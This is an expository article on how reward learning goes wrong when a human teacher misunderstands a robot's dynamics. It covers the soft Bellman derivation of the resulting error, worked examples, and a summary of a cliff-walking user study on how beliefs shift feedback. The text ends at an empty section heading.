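# Reward learning when the human teacher has a wrong model of the robot

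## What does reward learning assume about the person who teaches?

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that let a robot or other AI system infer what a person wants from what that person does. The person, or teacher, may demonstrate a task, score the robot's attempts, choose between two attempts, push the robot's arm aside or switch the robot off. The system, or learner, uses this evidence to infer a reward function, a numerical score for situations or actions that represents what the teacher wants. Most of these methods assume that the teacher knows how the robot works.

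Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can handle most floors but cannot grip hardwood, so it may get stuck if it enters a room with a hardwood floor. Its owner does not know this. When the robot cleans everything except the living room, which has a hardwood floor, the owner gives it a low rating, although it was right to stay out. An owner who thinks the robot cleans one room at a time may also rate it too highly if it gets stuck in the living room and slowly manages to clean it. Both ratings are sincere, but Gong and Zhang call such ratings "biased (not just noisy)".

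### The robot's task as a decision process

Researchers usually describe the robot's task as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The model has a set of states and a set of actions. For the vacuum cleaner, a state records where it stands, how much charge it has and which rooms are still dirty, and driving forward is one action. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities are the robot's dynamics. The hardwood problem is part of the dynamics, because the command "forward" moves the robot forward on carpet but mostly spins its wheels on hardwood. The reward function $R$ scores what happens. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 3.5.

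A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from that state onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same total when the robot's first action is $a$. Both depend on the reward function and the dynamics.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner stands at the living-room door. To the owner, a clean living room is worth 2, a stuck robot −2, and a robot that drives past 0. The robot actually gets across the hardwood one time in five, so going in is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.2, and driving past is better. The owner believes it gets across nine times in ten, which would make going in worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6, and so better than driving past. The owner wants the same things in both calculations, so the better action changes only because the dynamics differ. Below, $T$ stands for the true dynamics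 and $T_H$ for the dynamics the teacher believes.

### From a choice to a reward

Planning derives behaviour from a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, inferring the reward function from observed behaviour. To do this, the learner needs a rule for how preferences produce behaviour, which *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) calls the behavioural model. The paper lists three standard models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. According to the paper, all three amount to assuming that the teacher is optimal apart from noise.

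Boltzmann rationality is the easiest to state. A better option is exponentially more likely to be the teacher's choice, and worse options still turn up now and then. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula of this kind covers many sorts of feedback:

$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, R(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(\beta\, R(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

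Here $c$ is the option the teacher picks, and the sum runs over all the options open to the teacher. The grounding function $\psi$ translates an option into a trajectory, which is the robot's path through states and actions. $\beta$ measures how reliably the teacher picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the teacher's chance of making a mistake approaches zero. The learner starts with a prior belief about which reward functions are likely and reweights each one by the probability of the teacher's choice under that function.

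The table below shows how the formula applies to the main kinds of feedback. The ratings row follows *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which extends the same scheme.

| Feedback | What the teacher chooses from | What the learner takes the choice to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the teacher could have shown | The trajectory shown |
| Comparison | Two trajectories | The preferred one |
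| Correction | Every push the teacher could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Off: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the path the robot was about to take |
| Rating | Scores within a fixed range | The trajectory that received the score |

The learner fills in the last column from its own knowledge of the robot, which is one way it can end up ignoring the teacher's beliefs. For example, an owner might lunge for the off switch because the vacuum cleaner seems about to drive down the stairs, when in fact it was about to turn. The owner is comparing standing still with a fall, but the learner compares standing still with the turn the robot had planned, and concludes that the owner dislikes turning there.

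Comparisons look safer because a teacher who has watched two complete recordings doesn't have to predict what happens next, and the formula contains no transition function. But a teacher who judges plans or unfinished attempts does have to predict the rest. Expectations also affect praise and blame. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people reward or punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so they interpret a punishment as a preference for the trajectory the teacher expected. That expectation depends on what the teacher believes about the robot.

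### Where the true dynamics enter

With demonstrations the dynamics come in openly. A teacher who steers a robot picks each action for the sake of what will follow, so the learner has to score actions by their long-run worth, $Q$. The usual equations come from maximum causal entropy IRL, and Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, set them out as follows:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

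$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

The top line applies the Boltzmann rule to single actions, with the rewards scaled to include $\beta$. At the living-room door, an owner who believes that going in is worth 1.6 sends the robot in with a probability of 83%. A learner that uses the true value, −1.2, assigns this a probability of only 23%.

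The middle line is the soft Bellman equation. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The weights in that average come from $T$, which appears nowhere else in the three equations.

The last line replaces the ordinary maximum with a "soft" one. With two options worth 1.6 and 0, the ordinary maximum is 1.6 and the soft one is about 1.78. The difference is a bonus for randomising between actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this bonus lets the learner treat poor actions as random mistakes, so that no demonstration is impossible under the model.

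To fit a reward function, the learner starts from a guess, works backwards from the final step to get $Q$ and $V$, derives the policy that a teacher with this reward would follow, and compares it with the demonstrations. If the real teacher visits carpets more than the predicted one does, the learner raises the reward for carpets and starts again. In statistical terms it is looking for the reward function under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. The probability of one trajectory is

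$$P(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest reading of this product. The factor $\pi$ describes what the teacher chose to do, which depends on the reward and on what the teacher believed would happen, $T_H$. The factor $T$ describes what the robot then did, which depends on physics. This second factor is the same for every candidate reward function, so it doesn't affect which one is learned. The dynamics can influence the learned reward only through $Q$, inside the policy, where $T_H$ belongs. A learner that uses $T$ there assumes that $T_H = T$.

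Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, call this the matched-dynamics assumption. They find it in IRL and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system trains on people's judgements of its behaviour, and they remark that it often goes unrecognised. It is easy to miss because the same symbol, $T$, stands for both the robot's real dynamics and the dynamics the teacher plans with. Gleave and Toyer, for instance, state in their derivation that the demonstrator must act in the same decision process that the learner assumes, so that the recorded transitions follow $T$. A mistaken teacher still meets that condition, because the wheels slip on real hardwood whatever the owner thinks. But Gleave and Toyer also assume, without saying so, that the teacher planned with $T$, which is false for a mistaken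 teacher.

### Errors that look alike

The word "misspecification" causes some confusion in this literature because it refers to two different mistakes. Reddy and colleagues use "internal model misspecification" to mean that the teacher has the wrong model of the dynamics, while Skalse and Abate use "misspecification" to mean that the learner has the wrong model of the teacher. The vacuum cleaner's owner makes the first mistake by being wrong about hardwood, and the learner makes the second by interpreting the low rating as if the owner were right about hardwood. The first mistake leads to the second only because the learner assumes matched dynamics. A learner that had an accurate model of the owner's beliefs could interpret the rating correctly. A learner can also misinterpret a perfectly informed teacher, for example by assuming the wrong discount factor.

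People also act against their own interests for reasons other than false beliefs. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) sort human errors by the part of the Bellman equation they alter.

Random noise can make a person choose something other than the best action. An owner who knows all about hardwood may still press the wrong button. These errors go in different directions and average out with more data, whereas a false belief biases the owner's choices in the same direction every time. Suppose the owner sends the vacuum cleaner into the living room ten times out of ten. A learner with the right reward function and the true dynamics assigns that record a probability of less than one in two million. If the learner uses the owner's beliefs about the dynamics instead, the probability is about 16%. Because noise explains the pattern poorly, a learner that holds the dynamics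 fixed will search for a different reward function.

Planning biases alter how a person weighs the future. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Alice knows the streets and is right about what each step leads to, but she discounts hyperbolically, which means she has a steep preference for whatever is close at hand. The same bias makes people take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Alice failed to foresee how tempting the doughnuts would be once she was outside the shop. This error is also systematic, and a learner that ignores it will overestimate how much she likes doughnuts.

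A person with a false belief about dynamics plans with the wrong transition function. Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their power over chance events, by raising each true probability to a power $n$ and rescaling. With $n = 2$, an action that works 80% of the time seems to work 94% of the time. In their model of optimism, the better an outcome would be, the more the person inflates its probability. This makes reward learning harder because the learner cannot treat the teacher's beliefs as independent of the teacher's wishes.

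These categories are not perfectly distinct. Reddy and colleagues point out that someone who knows the real dynamics may still plan with a simplified version to save mental effort, and so behave just like someone with a false belief. People can also be wrong about the state of the world but right about its dynamics. In another example from Evans and colleagues, a person may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed.

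Lastly, the learner itself may have the dynamics wrong, which was the main concern of Herman and colleagues. Experts demonstrate good behaviour in good places, so a learner that has to estimate the dynamics from demonstrations sees very little of what happens elsewhere. They tested a navigation task over satellite images in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. An expert sensibly goes round the trees, but a learner that thinks forest is easy to cross could conclude that the expert dislikes trees. Here the expert is right and the learner is wrong, the reverse of the vacuum cleaner example. The remedy is also different, because more experience with the robot will correct the learner's dynamics but not the owner's beliefs.

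### From the perfect expert to the mistaken one

Early work did not allow for any of these errors. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", and their main worry was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), likewise assumed the expert was trying to maximise a reward, which they expressed as a weighted sum of known features. The maximum entropy methods that Ziebart and colleagues introduced from 2008 allowed for human error, but only as noise.

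Some researchers were already inferring beliefs from actions. Reddy and colleagues mention two examples. In 2013, Golub and colleagues proposed a way to estimate an internal dynamics model from how a subject controls a brain-machine interface. Rafferty and colleagues diagnosed students' misconceptions in educational games by choosing from a fixed list of candidates. Evans and colleagues inferred preferences, false beliefs and discounting together, but the beliefs were about the state of the world. Herman and colleagues then treated the teacher's believed dynamics as an unknown, along with the reward and the true dynamics, but in their experiments they set the believed and true dynamics equal.

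Reddy and colleagues put this distinction into practice in 2018 by estimating $T_H$ from tasks with known rewards and using it to interpret behaviour on new ones. Two years later, Gong and Zhang inferred the reward and the belief together from ratings. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the older behavioural model, in which the probability of a demonstration depends on the $Q$-values and on $\beta$, with no separate term for what the teacher thinks the robot will do.

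## How does a false belief about the robot become a wrong reward?

Shaheen, West and Zhang warn on the web page for their study that a learner that assumes the teacher understands the robot's dynamics correctly can mistake a misconception for a true preference. If the teacher plans with the soft Bellman equations, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of the mistake.

### Deriving the error

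Suppose the teacher has a reward function $r(s,a)$, which depends on the state and the action, and plans with the believed dynamics $T_H$. Let $V$ be the soft value function that results. The soft Bellman equations then fix the log-probability of each action:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_H(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - V(s)$$

The learner observes $\pi$ and works backwards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that fits a given policy when the dynamics are known. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and exactly one reward function makes $\pi$ the soft-optimal policy and $v$ its value function. With $\beta = 1$ it is

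$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

Cao and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans with $T$. Here the policy comes from someone who plans with $T_H$, and the learner uses $T$ anyway. Putting the first equation into the second and choosing $v = V$ leaves

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T_H(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, V(s')$$

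The learned reward is the true reward plus an error. The error is the difference in value, to the teacher, between the future the teacher expected and the future that would really occur. It is zero wherever the teacher is right about the robot, or is wrong only about something that doesn't affect this value, such as which of two equally good rooms the robot will end up in.

The learner does not know $V$, so it may settle on a different $v$. If $v = V - \Phi$, the learned reward has an extra term, $\gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, known as potential shaping. After discounting, this term adds $\Phi(s')$ when the robot enters a state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole path, everything cancels except the amount for the starting state, which no action can change. Potential shaping therefore changes the rewards but not which behaviour is best in that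 environment. The error from a false belief generally doesn't have this form, so it doesn't cancel.

### The edge and the detour

A robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and −10 for falling into a hole. It can walk along the edge of the hole or take a detour that lowers its total reward by 4. The robot never slips on the edge, but the teacher believes it will fall into the hole one time in three. The task ends at the goal or in the hole, so we can set $\gamma = 1$. We also set $\beta = 1$.

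The teacher values the two routes as follows:

$$Q(\text{edge}) = \tfrac{2}{3}(10) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-10) = 3.33 \qquad Q(\text{detour}) = 10 - 4 = 6$$

The difference of 2.67 makes the teacher choose the detour 93.5% of the time. A teacher who knew that the edge was safe would choose the detour 1.8% of the time.

The learner knows that the edge is safe. Suppose it also knows what the goal and the hole are worth and that walking along the edge carries no penalty, so it has to infer only the worth of the detour. In the learner's model, both routes are certain to reach the goal, so only the worth of the detour can explain the teacher's choice. To produce a 93.5% preference, the detour must be worth $\log(0.935/0.065) = +2.67$. The learner therefore concludes that the teacher likes taking the detour, when its real worth to the teacher is −4.

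The formula gives the same answer. The teacher expects 3.33 from the edge where the robot would get 10, so the error is −6.67 on the edge and 0 on the detour. This learner fixes the edge's reward at zero, so it has to add 6.67 to both actions at the starting point (a case of potential shaping). That raises the detour's reward from −4 to +2.67.

The size of the error depends on both the teacher's belief and the difference in worth between the goal and the hole, which is 20 here. If the teacher thinks the robot slips with probability $p$, the learned worth of the detour is $-4 + 20p$. At $p = 0.1$ this is −2, half the true value of −4, and above $p = 0.2$ it is positive. If the hole were worth −100, the original belief of one in three would make the detour's learned worth about +33.

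### Copying hides the error, and moving exposes it

The error in the learned reward doesn't show on the original path. A robot that plans with this reward in the same soft way as the teacher takes the detour 93.5% of the time, exactly as the teacher does, so a designer who tested it against new demonstrations would find a perfect match. The detour wastes effort, but the teacher has no reason to object because they think the edge is dangerous.

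Suppose the robot is now in a building that has no edges, where one route to the goal includes a single stretch like the detour and the other includes two. The teacher's rewards for these routes are −4 and −8. The teacher has no false beliefs about this building and would choose the longer route 1.8% of the time. The robot assigns the routes rewards of +2.67 and +5.33, so it chooses the longer one 93.5% of the time. If the building had a loop of such stretches, each lap would increase the robot's total reward, and it would have no reason ever to reach the goal.

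This is a serious problem because people learn reward functions largely so that a robot can work in new places. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) explain in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that people infer a reward instead of cloning the teacher's behaviour because they don't necessarily know where the robot will have to work. They add that some environments amplify even small errors in the reward. If the robot only has to imitate the teacher in the same place, a learned reward that is wrong about the teacher's motives can still be good enough.

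A learned reward can fail to transfer even when the teacher has no false beliefs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, the standard behavioural models cannot guarantee the right optimal policy under new dynamics, even if the teacher fits the model perfectly. Suppose the robot never falls from the edge and the teacher knows this. The teacher's choices there give no information about how bad a fall would be, so a learner could assign any reward to falling and fit the data equally well. That reward would matter only if the edge were slippery. In the worked example, the learner already knows the hole's reward, so the error comes entirely from the teacher's false belief.

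### Invented, reversed and underrated preferences

The teacher at the edge is cautious because they believe in a danger that does not exist, and the learner infers from this caution a preference the teacher does not have. Other false beliefs produce different errors.

If the teacher believes the robot's controls are reversed, the learner can infer the opposite of what the teacher wants. Suppose pressing "up" sends a robot to a charging dock worth 5, and pressing "down" sends it to a stairwell worth −5. The teacher thinks the buttons do the opposite, so they almost always press "down", trying to send the robot to the dock. The learner has the correct model of the buttons, observes the teacher sending the robot to the stairwell, and infers that the stairwell is worth 5 and the dock −5. Gong and Zhang got this result in a simulation with up and down reversed, where the methods that assumed the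 true dynamics converged in the "completely opposite direction".

A real person would probably notice swapped buttons after a press or two. The formula assumes the teacher's beliefs stay the same during teaching, so it applies better to mistakes that persist despite practice. Reddy and colleagues make the same assumption and consider it reasonable for people who have some experience of a robot but still find it hard to control. One such mistake may be about inertia, which people tend to ignore or underestimate when they judge how objects move.

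Overconfidence leads the learner to underrate a cost. Reverse the facts of the edge example, so that the robot really does slip one time in three and the teacher believes the edge is safe. The teacher now takes the edge 98.2% of the time. Suppose the learner knows the true risk and the cost of the detour, but not how bad the hole is. Call the hole's worth $h$. The edge has to beat the detour by 4 to explain the teacher's choices:

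$$\tfrac{2}{3}(10) + \tfrac{1}{3}h = 6 + 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = 10$$

The learner infers that falling into the hole is as good as reaching the goal, because the teacher behaves as though every trip along the edge ends at the goal. A robot with this reward would have no reason to avoid a hole anywhere.

Hong and colleagues simulated a similar overconfidence on a grid with patches of lava, where the robot could head for a distant goal or settle for a smaller reward of 1 at a waypoint. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a direction the demonstrator hadn't chosen. Demonstrators who underestimated this chance came to prefer the goal, even when the waypoint was much closer and the robot could reach it safely. A learner using the correct 30% figure would tend to overestimate the goal's reward from these risky choices, because that reward was the only unknown and the lava penalty was fixed.

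### More demonstrations make the learner surer of the wrong answer

Watching the teacher for longer doesn't help. Cao and colleagues explain that as the recordings grow, the proportion of times the teacher chooses each action in a state approaches its true probability under the teacher's policy. The learner therefore estimates that policy more accurately, but still interprets it with $T$.

In the edge example, 100 observed choices would give the learner an estimate of about +2.67 for the detour, when the correct value is −4. The standard error would be about 0.4. After 10,000 choices, the standard error would fall to about 0.04, but the estimate would still be about +2.67.

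Data from a different place can be more useful. Cao and colleagues prove that policies from two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the demonstrators share one reward and plan correctly in both. If no single reward fits both policies, at least one of these assumptions is false. If the learner also watched the teacher in the building without edges, it would infer a reward of −4 for a detour, which contradicts the +2.67 from the edge path. The learner could then tell that its model is wrong somewhere, but not that the teacher's belief about the edge is the cause. A learner with a more flexible reward model could also remove the contradiction by concluding that the teacher dislikes edges.

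### The reward features decide where the error lands

Most learners express the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a route or the presence of an edge, and learn only the weights. The error from the teacher's false belief therefore ends up in the weights of whichever features the designer chose. The table shows the result for four choices of features in the original example, where the edge is safe but the teacher fears it.

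| What the learner can adjust | What it learns | What the robot does elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of a detour | +2.67 | Takes the longer of two edge-free routes |
| Worth of walking along an edge | −6.67 | Chooses well between edge-free routes, but avoids safe edges |
| Both, with a preference for small weights | Detour +1.33, edge −1.33 | Makes both mistakes |
| Worth of the hole | Nothing, because in its model the robot never falls | Acts on whatever value it started with |

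An error in the edge weight makes the robot too cautious near edges, even though the edge weight looks like the best place for it, being close to what the teacher was wrong about. The robot would accept a detour of up to 6.67 to avoid an edge that the teacher could plainly see was safe. At an edge where it really does slip one time in three, it would count the danger twice, once in the dynamics and once in the reward, and accept a detour of up to 13.33 when avoiding the edge is worth at most 6.67.

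Unlike the learners in the first three rows, the learner in the last row fits the demonstrations poorly. Under its model, a teacher with these preferences would take the detour 1.8% of the time whatever the hole is worth, but the real teacher takes it 93.5% of the time. If the learner could also adjust $\beta$, its best fit would be $\beta = 0$, which means treating the teacher's choices as random. A designer can detect this failure by checking the fit, but that check would miss the failures in the first three rows, where the fit is perfect.

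Restricting the reward can also help in theory. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the assumed dynamics can, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong reward, but their proof relies on rewards that can vary with the next state, so it doesn't apply when the reward depends only on the state and the action. The restriction helps only if the teacher's real reward satisfies it and the learner considers only rewards that do.

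Even then, the learned reward ranks all policies correctly only if the false belief makes a Boltzmann-rational teacher act exactly like a well-informed one who is more or less noisy. A mild false belief about the edge would meet this condition. A teacher who expects a slip one time in ten values the edge at 8 and the detour at 6, and so takes the edge 88% of the time, as a well-informed teacher with $\beta = 0.5$ would. The learner infers a penalty of 2 for the detour instead of 4, but the robot still prefers the edge. A teacher who expects a slip one time in three fails the condition, because they usually take the detour, and a well-informed teacher would never take it more than half the time, however noisy.

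## Do people's beliefs about the robot change the feedback they give?

The formula for the error in the learned reward assumes that a teacher's feedback follows the dynamics the teacher believes in. According to Shaheen and colleagues, earlier work on multi-step tasks mostly took this for granted. They tested it in a randomised trial with 211 people and presented the results at IJCAI-ECAI in August 2026. They tried to change what people believed about the ground under a game character while keeping the character's goal the same. People's feedback changed by about one standard deviation, and part of that change was associated with a measured change in belief.

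### The cliff-walking trial

Participants helped a character called Elfie the Elf plan a walk to a cookie. Each map had 6 by 12 tiles, 12 to 25 of which were holes. On stable ground, Elfie always moves as planned. On slippery ground, she has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole whenever she stands next to one. The researchers made 20 maps and worked out the best plan on each map for both kinds of ground, with a reward of −1 for each step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole. They chose maps where the two plans start out the same and then separate widely, so that a participant's preferred path would show which kind of ground they had in mind.

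The researchers shaped beliefs in two stages. In the first, they showed everyone pictures of two settings, one with dry yellow grass and one with ice and snow, and randomly assigned each person to play in one of them. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a plan that ran close to the cliff edge and on a plan that stayed well away from it. They also drew a path of their own. The ratings and drawings gave the researchers a baseline for each person's beliefs and behaviour.

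In the second stage, participants read one of two short texts, chosen by a second random draw and presented as new information. The safe text said that the tiles were stable and that cliff edges were "completely safe". The danger text said that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs, so Elfie could fall if her plan took her past an edge. Both texts said that tiles away from the cliffs were always safe. Participants then rated the edge plan again, and the researchers used this second rating to measure their belief.

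They went on to play three games in random order, each with a practice map and five scored rounds:

- In the comparison game, they chose between two paths, one based on the stable plan and one on the slippery plan.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a path that the computer had already drawn.
- In the off-switch game, they could place up to five obstacles. Each one cut Elfie's plan short and made the computer find a new route from there.

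For every game, the researchers scored how close a participant's paths came to the slippery plan and how far they were from the stable one. A higher score means more cautious feedback. They rescaled the scores so that one unit is one standard deviation across the sample.

Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, because watching her slip or pass an edge safely would have changed their beliefs during the experiment. The researchers told them in advance that the games involved only planning, and excluded anyone who failed the comprehension questions three times.

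### How much of the effect went through belief

Random assignment can show that the text changed the feedback, but not why. Mediation analysis is an attempt to explain why. It splits the effect into a part that passes through a measured intermediate step, here the rated risk of slipping, and a part that doesn't.

The method uses two regressions. The first estimates $a$, how much the text changed the rated risk. The second estimates $b$, how much more cautious feedback was for each extra unit of rated risk among people who read the same text. The product $a \times b$ is the indirect effect, the part of the text's effect on feedback that goes through belief. The second regression also estimates the direct effect, which is how much feedback differed between the two texts among people who gave the same risk rating.

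| Effect of the safe text, compared with the danger text | Grass setting | Ice setting |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rated risk ($a$) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in caution per unit of rated risk ($b$) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect ($a \times b$), with 95% confidence interval | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The minus signs mean the safe text made people less cautious. Neither confidence interval includes zero, so the indirect effect is statistically significant in both settings. The direct effects are also significant, so the risk rating explains only part of the text's effect.

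The text's total effect, indirect plus direct, was similar on grass (about −1.07) and ice (about −0.99). The indirect effect, through rated risk, made up a little over half of the total on grass and a third on ice. This contrast may be due to chance, because the difference between the two indirect effects was −0.267, with a confidence interval from −0.641 to 0.102, which includes zero.

The type of feedback made no detectable difference to either the indirect or the direct effect. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that a designer can't avoid the problem by switching from, say, comparisons to corrections. This is plausible, but each setting had only about half of the 211 participants, which may be too few to detect a moderate difference. The comparison game also used plans, so the trial didn't test comparisons between recordings of finished walks.

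### What the trial leaves open

The total effect is the trial's firmest result because it depends only on the random draw. The claim that the texts worked partly by changing beliefs needs more assumptions, because the researchers could randomise the texts but not the beliefs, so $b$ is still a correlation. A timid person might rate the edge as riskier and also like wide detours, without the belief causing the preference. The researchers adjusted for each person's earlier rating and path, which removes some of this problem but not necessarily all.

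People may also have complied with the text without believing it. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which path to choose, but the danger text opened with "BE CAREFUL!" and the safe one with "Relax", which are both instructions about how to behave. Such compliance could account for some of the direct effect. Measurement error could also account for some of it, because a single rating from 1 to 5 is a crude measure of belief, and any influence of belief that the rating missed would count as direct. The estimate of the indirect effect could therefore be too low as well as too high.

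Texts can also be ambiguous. In a robot-arm study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants learned that the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop" and then gave a demonstration. Some took this as a request to show a safe working distance and moved the arm closer to the laptop than they had before. Others kept it as far away as they could. Shaheen and colleagues at least checked how their texts had changed people's ratings. An even better test might change beliefs without text, as Gong and Zhang's user study did through the robot's appearance.

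The difference between the two kinds of ground was also extreme. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking in circles forever loses at most 10, while stopping once beside a hole on slippery ground has a one-in-three chance of losing 100, so Elfie would do better to walk in circles forever than to make that one stop. Most misconceptions about real robots are probably milder and may affect feedback less.

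The sample was also narrow, with about 97% of participants affiliated with Arizona State University and an average age of 20. Shaheen and colleagues add that planning a route over dangerous ground may be harder, which could itself change the feedback. Their results support the first step in the argument, that people's beliefs about the robot change their feedback. They don't show how wrong a learned reward would be, because the study didn't fit a reward function to any of the feedback.

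### Feedback on a real robot

The trial needs support from studies with physical robots, and the closest recent one changed people's experience of a robot instead of what they read about it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could grab the arm and redirect it whenever they thought it necessary. Without intervention, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the other half.

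People failed to correct 2.8% of the good robot's failures and 11.3% of the poor robot's. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought people would trust the good robot and so miss more of its mistakes. People also interrupted 9.8% of the good robot's successful attempts, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt.

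This matters because many learners treat a teacher's silence as approval. If silence is less reliable with a poor robot, a learner that ignores the teacher's expectations will mistake more failures for good behaviour. The study had only ten people in each of its six conditions, and the explanation about standards is a guess that the researchers made after seeing the results. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a particular belief will push feedback in the obvious direction.

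### Which false beliefs to expect

Shaheen and colleagues gave participants a set of beliefs, but teachers usually bring their own. Research on intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects move, gives some idea of what those beliefs are. In 1981 Caramazza, McCloskey and Green showed students a ball swinging on a cord and asked them to draw its path after someone cut the cord. Donley and Ashcraft (1992), in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom*, report that 75% of the students got it wrong. They also list other common errors, such as believing that a bomb dropped from a moving plane falls straight down, or that a marble keeps curving after it leaves a spiral tube. In Donley and Ashcraft's own study, physics courses corrected some of these errors, but the improvement varied widely from problem to problem.

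A teacher who believes that dropped objects always fall straight down could easily mislead a robot. Suppose the teacher tells a moving robot to drop a parcel when the parcel is directly above a bin. The parcel keeps its forward speed and lands beyond the bin. If the robot knows the physics and assumes the teacher does too, it may conclude that the teacher wants parcels on the floor beyond the bin.

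But someone who draws an object's path incorrectly can still judge its motion well when acting on it. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul asked students to solve the pendulum problem in three ways, by catching the falling ball in a bucket, cutting the cord at the right moment to hit a bucket, and drawing the ball's path. For 24 of the 32 students analysed, a model based on Newton's laws plus some uncertainty best explained their catching and cutting. Only 7 of them drew paths that roughly fitted the same laws.

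$T_H$ may therefore depend on how the learner asks. A teacher might rely on fairly accurate knowledge when guiding a robot's arm by hand, but on much less accurate knowledge when drawing a route on a tablet. This doesn't contradict the finding that feedback type made no difference in the cliff-walking trial, since all three of its games used plans on a map and all participants got their beliefs from a text. Smith and colleagues also found that errors varied much more from person to person in drawing than in catching, so it would be hard to find one correction for bad drawings that suited everyone.

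Teachers may also overestimate their own influence. Thompson's *Illusions of Control* (1999) describes this illusion as common even in situations of pure chance. It is most likely when people are personally involved, know the situation well, know in advance which outcome they want and concentrate on success. All of these conditions apply to someone teaching a robot a familiar task. Such a teacher would probably think the robot follows commands more reliably than it does, and would take risks that a reward-learning algorithm could misinterpret as indifference to accidents.

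The evidence for the illusion of control is weaker than its fame suggests. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, cites four 1995 experiments that tried to replicate Ellen Langer's 1975 work, and argues that the effect is less robust than she implied. Langer and Roth's related finding, that people who win early in a game of chance come to think they are good at predicting it, has held up better. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2023) describes a preregistered online replication attempt. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists that attempt as successful, with a smaller effect than expected, and a second attempt as mixed. If the finding carries over to robots, a lucky first session could make a teacher overconfident.

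Some false beliefs are about how the robot learns rather than how it moves. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it sets of coloured shapes. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher understands the goal and wants to convey "different shapes and colors", but shows three colours and only two shapes. The robot learns only about colours because the examples convey less than the teacher thinks.

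### Would watching the robot cure the belief?

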